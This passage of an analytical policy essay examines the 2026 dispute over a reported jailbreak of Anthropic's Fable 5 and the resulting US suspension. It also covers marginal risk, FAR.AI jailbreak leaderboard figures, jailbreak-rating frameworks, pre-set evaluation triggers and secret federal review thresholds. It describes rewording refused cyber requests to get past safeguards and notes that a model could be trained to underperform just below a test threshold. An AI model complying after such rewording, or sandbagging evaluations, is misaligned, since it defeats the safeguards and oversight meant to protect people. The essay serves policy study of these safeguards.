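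That finding is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic blocks many requests that it thinks are harmless. It screens requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous cyber work, and sets them to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. The harmless requests blocked this way form a safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can get some of these requests through without unlocking the dangerous abilities that the margin protects, and Anthropic says this bypass did only that.

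Officials described something far more serious, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The two accounts can't both be right unless the officials had evidence that Anthropic hadn't seen. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

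Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the research paper and gives the most detailed outside account of it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request but complied when they reworded it, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to get working scripts. She considered the result ordinary defensive work.

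Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, so she is well placed to judge. But she saw the paper because Anthropic sent it to her, and she signed an open letter asking for the controls to end. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Alex Stamos, another security expert, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. He also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

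More than 80 security executives and experts signed the open letter. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so their letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about the bypass. Their claim also fits poorly with AISI's April tests, in which Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, but it defended itself by saying that the bypass hadn't reached those abilities.

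### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The second term, the baseline, is the damage attackers would cause without the new model, using older models, hacking tools and their own skills. Suppose that damage is $100 million a year, and would be $103 million if they could also use the new model. The marginal risk is $3 million a year, even if the new model is used in attacks that cause $60 million of damage, because most of those attacks would have happened anyway with other tools.

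Anthropic applied this to the bypass by giving less capable models the tasks in Amazon's report. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained little or nothing by using the bypass for those tasks.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these comparisons. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as open-source, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, could restrict their own older models.

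The type of attacker also matters. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Such services already employ skilled hackers, so a bypass that found only minor, known flaws would have given them almost nothing, but one that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 might have helped them a great deal.

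The retests leave that second possibility open. Known and planted flaws are convenient for a demonstration because the researchers can check the answers, but they may also be easy to find. The demonstration therefore sets only a lower bound on what the bypass could reach, and weaker models that match it may not match everything else the bypass might have made possible. Anthropic also doesn't say how quickly or reliably the weaker models found the flaws, and a tool that does the same work much faster would still help an attacker.

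A better test would run Fable 5 with the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the safeguards would still have been blocking the abilities that weaker models lack. If it did about as well as Mythos 5, the government would have had strong grounds for a suspension. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it describes testing only the tasks in Amazon's report.

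Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be stronger evidence if it came directly from CAISI, with its test results. CAISI's reported view is also compatible with Amazon's finding, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

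The government and Anthropic seem to have compared different things. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce. An official compared the whole underlying model with other whole models, saying that others on the market didn't pose the same risk because they hadn't reached Mythos's level of capability (Fortune, 2026). That is the right comparison only if an attacker can get past the safeguards altogether. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis written three days after the letter, likewise treats the case for a blanket ban as depending on whether Anthropic's filters work.

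Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of its advanced capabilities. That request suggests that officials were already worried about capability itself, and that the bypass prompted them to act on that concern.

### The case for suspending access

On 12 June, officials had to decide before anyone outside Anthropic and Amazon could have checked much. Amazon, which had reported the problem, had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious reason to exaggerate. There was also reason to think the bypass might extend further. According to Anthropic's report on Fable 5, as cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI had developed a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards, within hours. It first worked in single exchanges, and within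 days AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model takes many steps. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would.

Delay could also have caused harm. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The US can lift a suspension as soon as the evidence improves, but nobody can return stolen data or undo an intrusion into a sensitive network.

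In an invented example, each week of suspension does 1 unit of harm. Each week of access does 20 units of harm if the bypass is serious and none if it isn't. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. A four-week suspension does 4 units of harm and prevents 80 if the bypass is serious, so the threshold is still 5 per cent. Officials therefore don't need less evidence for a suspension just because it is short.

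They gain the chance to change their minds. If they put the probability at 10 per cent on the first day, they should suspend access, then restore it if tests bring the probability down to 2 per cent a few days later. This argument supports a suspension only for as long as it takes to run the tests.

The first weeks might also be unusually dangerous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If damage would have been 50 a week until then, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. But this argument concerns what the underlying model could do to unprepared networks, so it would have applied equally before the release, which the government had reportedly approved.

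Officials also said they had tried something milder first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, a privacy association.

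Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. One told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source on the government's side who said that Anthropic at first dismissed the issue as not real. If Anthropic did refuse to engage, a suspension was much easier to defend, because officials couldn't rely on the company to fix the problem.

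A milder remedy existed, but it took time. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right. If weaker models could already do everything the bypass allowed, as Anthropic's own retests suggested, blocking it inconvenienced users while removing almost no risk.

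The evidence hardly fits the decision to suspend Mythos 5, because it concerned a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic already supplies Mythos 5 without most of those safeguards. Officials were also concerned about who could use Mythos 5. Some weeks earlier, they had threatened Anthropic with export controls over access for a foreign organisation with suspected links to the Chinese Communist Party, and Anthropic cut that organisation off. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's release. Evidence about Glasswing's partners could have justified removing some of them, or restricting Mythos 5 alone, but it had little to do with Fable 5.

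On the public record, a brief suspension of Fable 5 was defensible, particularly if Anthropic had refused to act, but eighteen days is harder to justify. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, and testing the bypass against harder tasks should have taken days. The suspension also caused harm that nobody could reverse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that companies that had built Fable 5 into their software faced interruptions even if they had no foreign users. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

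The government's stated reasons for lifting the controls don't show what it had learned. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reported that, besides the classifier, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Officials may have decided that the bypass was minor, that the repair was good enough, or that they could now trust the company. Only the first would mean the original suspension had rested on a mistake.

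### When the baseline moves or is itself unsafe

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to restrict one model while everything else stays the same, but it can mislead a government that uses it for every decision.

Suppose a regulator objects only when a release adds more than $10 million a year to expected damage. If ten models in a row each add $8 million to the previous total, the regulator approves all ten, and expected annual damage rises by $80 million. To prevent this, the regulator could measure every model against a fixed starting date or limit the total. The first is difficult because attackers do have the newer tools, and the second because someone has to decide which developer gets the last of the allowance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the choice of baseline as an open question.

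The baseline may also be unsafe from the start. In July the research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biology.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
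|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These figures come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak, although FAR.AI tested the model after the new classifier was in place and used fairly basic attacks.

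They also expose a problem with comparing models. If attackers can get past Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58, a second model with similar abilities and equally weak safeguards adds little risk. Each developer could then use the other's model as an excuse. Restricting only one model would achieve little, but restricting both might achieve a lot. A regulator should therefore ask what would happen if it applied the same rule to every comparable model it can regulate.

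This doesn't justify the June suspension, in which the government did the opposite. It restricted the model with unusually strong safeguards and left alone the weaker models that could reproduce the demonstration. If those flaws and that exploit code were dangerous enough to justify action, they were also dangerous coming from GPT-5.5.

### Four criteria for rating a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks using four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

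| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist work to find, or the finder keeps it secret | Anyone can look it up |

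A later draft from Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and end up at level 0, while on the officials' account it would score near the top for capability gain and probably for breadth. The scale would have shown that they disagreed mainly about capability gain, though not who was right. A few days of testing could have narrowed that disagreement.

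Adding the scores can give two very different jailbreaks the same total. A secret, difficult jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help with one task could score 4, 0, 0 and 0, while a mediocre one could score 1 on all four measures. A government worried about a hostile state should care much more about the first, because such a state has the patience and skill to use a difficult technique. Assessors would have to use their discretion to separate the two.

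The draft also does little to link severity levels to responses. Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but it doesn't propose what a government should do at each level. CNAS goes further by proposing that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it against other companies' models. Its criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but also cover whether a jailbreak keeps working in long tasks where the model acts on its own. The possible responses range from a repair to ending public access, with wider changes to safeguards and access limited to verified users in between. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

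Anthropic's proposal seems to have a successor from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as Kumari notes in *Explained*. The Forum has published version 1.0 of a very similar framework, with four scores from zero to three. Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Both frameworks come from companies whose products the ratings would cover, so a government that adopts either should choose the baseline itself.

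The baseline in both moves with technology. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero makes sense for a flaw that defenders know how to find and repair. It makes less sense for an ability such as breaking into hardened networks, which could also drop to zero once several models have it, even if most networks still couldn't withstand it. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. The scale can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government deciding how much total danger to accept needs a measure whose baseline stays fixed as models improve.

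## Should the response be fixed before the test is run?

Officials who used Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would still have to choose a response, either after seeing the rating or beforehand. A pre-stated trigger is a result, or range of results, for which a body commits to a particular action in advance. For example, a company might promise not to release a model publicly if any tester can get it to complete a simulated network attack.

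### Why choose the response first

If a body writes its triggers down, listing an action beside each possible result, anyone who reads the list can check whether the test is relevant before it runs. In the invented example with the cost of restriction at 10, a body that made such a list for Test B would have written "restrict" beside both results, and could have saved its money or looked for a better test.

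A commitment also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Suppose evaluators test a dangerous model on five independent measures, and it has a 20 per cent chance of looking safe on each. The chance that it looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A company that decides afterwards which measure matters most can therefore find a reassuring result about two times in three. If it has to name the measure first, the chance is 20 per cent. Naming the measure first also stops officials who already want to restrict a harmless model from picking one alarming figure out of the results.

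*MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI systems in high-stakes fields, calls for setting minimum scores before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them. The team behind it tried the method on a system that writes reports about statistical results, but set no minimums in advance. The system averaged 0.92, but with a minimum of 0.80 on every part of the evaluation, it would have failed two parts, comparing methods and describing limitations. The team reported this, but because it chose the 0.80 afterwards, readers can't tell whether the system fell short of what its users needed.

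### A sample entry for an evaluation card

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of what evaluators should report, drawing on a review of 52 papers about AI evaluation. According to the checklist, evaluators should state which concrete decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions, such as withholding a model, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. They should also report the decision rules they set before the run, the results they expected, any departures from the plan they allow, and the uses that readers should avoid. The STREAM standard's question about what evidence would have changed a company's conclusion has a similar purpose.

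An entry for a company's release committee might look like this. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release Model M to the public with its current cyber safeguards; the release committee decides on 1 March |
| Test | Ten skilled testers each have five days to make the public version complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network |
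| Already known | Without safeguards, the model finishes the attack in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Expected result | One or two testers get past step 10, and none finishes |
| If no tester gets past step 10 | Release the model with its current safeguards |
| If any tester gets past step 10 but none finishes | Strengthen the safeguards and repeat the test before release |
| If any tester finishes | Offer the model only to vetted customers until new safeguards pass the test |
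| If fewer than eight testers use their full time and none gets past step 10 | Repeat the test |
| Permitted departures | Only for a fault in the test or new evidence about the model; the committee's chair publishes the reason |
| Not to be used for | Decisions about publishing the weights or about biological risks |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, its tools or its safeguards change |

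The test is relevant to the decision because different results lead to different actions. An incomplete test invalidates only a reassuring result, since one tester's success is enough to show that the safeguards can fail.

Writing the entry also helps the committee notice that ten testers may be too few. Even if none of them gets past step 10, up to about a quarter of similar testers might be able to. With 30 testers, that upper limit would be about one in ten. If the committee realised this only after a reassuring result, it would be under pressure to release the model anyway.

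Few evaluators seem to publish anything like this. Reuel and colleagues built a public platform that collects about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Its field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some companies may have plans they don't publish.

The platform has no field for decisions or triggers. Reuel and colleagues left out commitments made before a run because these rarely appear in published reports, and they feared that requiring them would discourage people from using the cards. The platform also doesn't determine whether a score meets a safety or regulatory threshold. The question about triggers is therefore in a proposed checklist, on which the team is consulting experts, and not yet in the working cards.

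### The case for discretion

A trigger can become outdated before anyone uses it. The best models now solve nearly all the Cybench hacking puzzles, so a trigger at 80 per cent would no longer help a regulator tell them apart. Scores also depend on how evaluators run a test. On the platform that Reuel and colleagues built, GPT-5's reported scores on a mathematics test, MATH-500, range from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent, so whether it had reached a trigger at 90 per cent would depend on whose result a regulator used. A trigger therefore has to specify the test conditions, but a more precise trigger may need revising sooner.

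A body may also set the wrong threshold. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue from their experience at Microsoft that no passing score suits every decision. One confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting the model, even if nobody knows how often this happens. A body that had promised to act only when a model failed in 5 per cent of attempts would have to wait or break its promise. Palia and colleagues think evaluators shouldn't invent a threshold from a score when no defensible one exists.

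Published triggers can also encourage gaming. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a test. A model at 49 per cent is hardly safer than one at 51, but the company can avoid the safeguards by training the model to do slightly worse on questions like those in the test.

These are good objections to a trigger that allows no exceptions. A body can answer most of them by taking the stated action by default, unless a named person publishes a reason not to. Palia and colleagues propose a record that would support this. It starts with the proposed action and the alternatives, names whoever accepts the remaining uncertainty, and preserves disagreements among reviewers. "Insufficient evidence" is an acceptable conclusion. They warn that the record could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing it instead of reasoning well.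 They do not report a study of whether it improves decisions.

The exceptions need limits, or the default will have little effect. A body has a good reason to depart from a trigger when it learns something it didn't know when it set the trigger, such as a fault in the test. The commercial cost of a delay usually doesn't qualify, because a company can estimate it beforehand and account for it when choosing the threshold.

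### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The company mainly argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. This is a serious argument, because one company's pause prevents little harm if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model. Halting development is also a very costly response to uncertain results like those of the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, which made the old pledge hard to apply in such cases.

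Transformer, a publication about AI policy, covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The obvious criticism is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and the new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge then. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, however alarming their test results were.

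A regulator could reduce the difficulty by applying one trigger to all the developers it regulates, though foreign competitors might still carry on. A company acting alone can more easily keep a promise it can afford. Anthropic's stricter safeguards for CB-1 models, for example, let it keep selling them. But a company can change commitments it wrote itself.

### A confidential federal threshold

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified benchmarking process sets the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order therefore provides for both a trigger and a response, which is early government access to the model. It allows 30 days for that access, while earlier drafts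 reportedly allowed 90.

Outsiders can't check how officials apply the trigger. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

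The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He wrote that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a developer may feel little freedom to refuse a review if it doesn't know what officials might do next.

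There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train their models on them, and the scores would mean much less. Realistic tasks might also teach attackers new methods or reveal which weaknesses the National Security Agency (NSA) knows about. But these reasons apply much less to a general description of the abilities that trigger a review.

Secrecy is also more troubling when the same person sets the threshold and applies it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If a director moved the threshold after seeing a result, nobody outside the process could tell, so having set one beforehand would do little to prevent reinterpretation.

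The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This could catch errors without exposing the tests to the public, but another layer of review takes time, and there is little to spare if the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

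### Publishing the threshold without the tests

The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests following the example of export controls. For decades, those rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish the cyber abilities that lead to a review and keep the tests secret. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training is complete, whether its model will face review.

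The comparison is limited because a company has to test a model to find out what it can do, whereas an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from a design. If the official tests are secret, the company can't be sure that its own tests will give the same result. Most developers would still know whether to expect a review if officials published a threshold such as "can take over a defended network without human help." Officials could release a few old tasks to help with borderline cases, if they accepted that developers would train on them.

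A public limit on training compute would be more predictable, but De Mooy would use it only for screening, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training.

De Mooy also wants officials to decide in advance what happens after a review begins. They would have to finish by a set date, give written reasons, and choose one of five outcomes, ranging from letting the release proceed to restricting the model under a named legal power. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This rule protects developers from endless delay, but it could let a dangerous model through because an agency was short of staff. Holding the model by default would avoid this, but it would turn a voluntary review into something close to a licensing requirement.

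On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA lists specifies a test result that would require a company to hold back a model. If the companies put such results in their standards, the auditors could at least check whether the companies held models back when required.

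### Do results change official decisions?

A trigger is useful only if someone will act on it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that repeated findings without action make inaction normal. If evaluators report that a model has reached a worrying level, nobody responds, and nothing visibly goes wrong, the next report may seem less urgent, even if the new model is more dangerous.

OpenAI's High rating gives Leicht's argument some support, since it was a notable precaution in 2025 and routine a year later. But the rating requires safeguards, so a routine rating doesn't mean that OpenAI did nothing. The lack of a disaster may mean that the safeguards worked, or that the danger was smaller than feared. Leicht's argument is stronger when evaluators send findings to a government that has no planned response.

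Executive Order 14409 is evidence that governments can act on evaluations without fixing a response in advance. Mondaq credits the April release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI policy. The administration, which disliked regulation, then set up pre-release reviews. It is hard to know how much this was due to test results and how much to publicity around the models. The June suspension of two Anthropic models also followed a technical finding, though officials hadn't published any criterion for acting on one.

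More often, a finding leads to calls for action, but the decision remains open. In November, a senator called for legislation and hearings after federal auditors published tests of four popular chatbots' safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

These public cases may not be typical. Under the federal framework, neither the companies nor the government has to say whether a review took place. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". It isn't clear from his comment whether the review changed how OpenAI released the model. Officials may be acting on or ignoring results that the public never sees.

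The government's testing centre could have provided some of the missing evidence. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing reports, according to an Associated Press story on HeadTopics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics of the centre's informal reporting to a White House office fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. Others think the arrangement could bring it more prominence and funding. If both happened, its results would influence decisions more but be less trustworthy.

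### When demands for evidence delay a decision

Officials can also use testing as a reason to wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. The tobacco industry, for example, long called for more research into whether smoking was harmful. A company that expects to lose from regulation has a reason to ask for another study.

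Setting triggers in advance makes it harder to stall by asking for more evidence. A regulator can ask anyone who wants more evidence what result would be enough. If they can't name one, a new test probably won't change their mind. People who want a restriction should likewise be able to say what result would lead them to drop it.

A person can still cause delay by setting a standard that no realistic result could meet. In the invented example, a positive result on Test A raises the chance of danger to 43 per cent. If an official requires 60 per cent before restricting the model, Test A cannot change the decision, even though the assumed losses justify restriction above 10 per cent. The body should work out beforehand whether any realistic result could meet the standard. If none could, it should decide with the evidence it has or explain why the standard is worth waiting for.

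### Persuasive tests and informative tests

In his RAND talk, Kevin Wei advises evaluators to test what policymakers will act on. This is sensible because officials may ignore a careful study of something they don't care about or can't change. But the advice may also lead evaluators to choose persuasive tests over informative ones.

Suppose evaluators stage a demonstration in which a model breaks into a mock hospital network. The network is so weak that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones could break in. If 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, 198 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones would succeed. A success therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to only 21 per cent. A minister might still find the demonstration far more convincing than a negative result on Test A, even though the negative result lowers the chance to 3.4 per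 cent.

To follow Wei's advice without staging a show, evaluators can describe the possible results to the minister before a test and ask what she would do after each. If she would do the same thing whatever the result, they can look for a test that bears on a choice she is willing to reconsider. They should also tell her how often a harmless model would produce the alarming result, which in the hospital demonstration is 95 times in 100.
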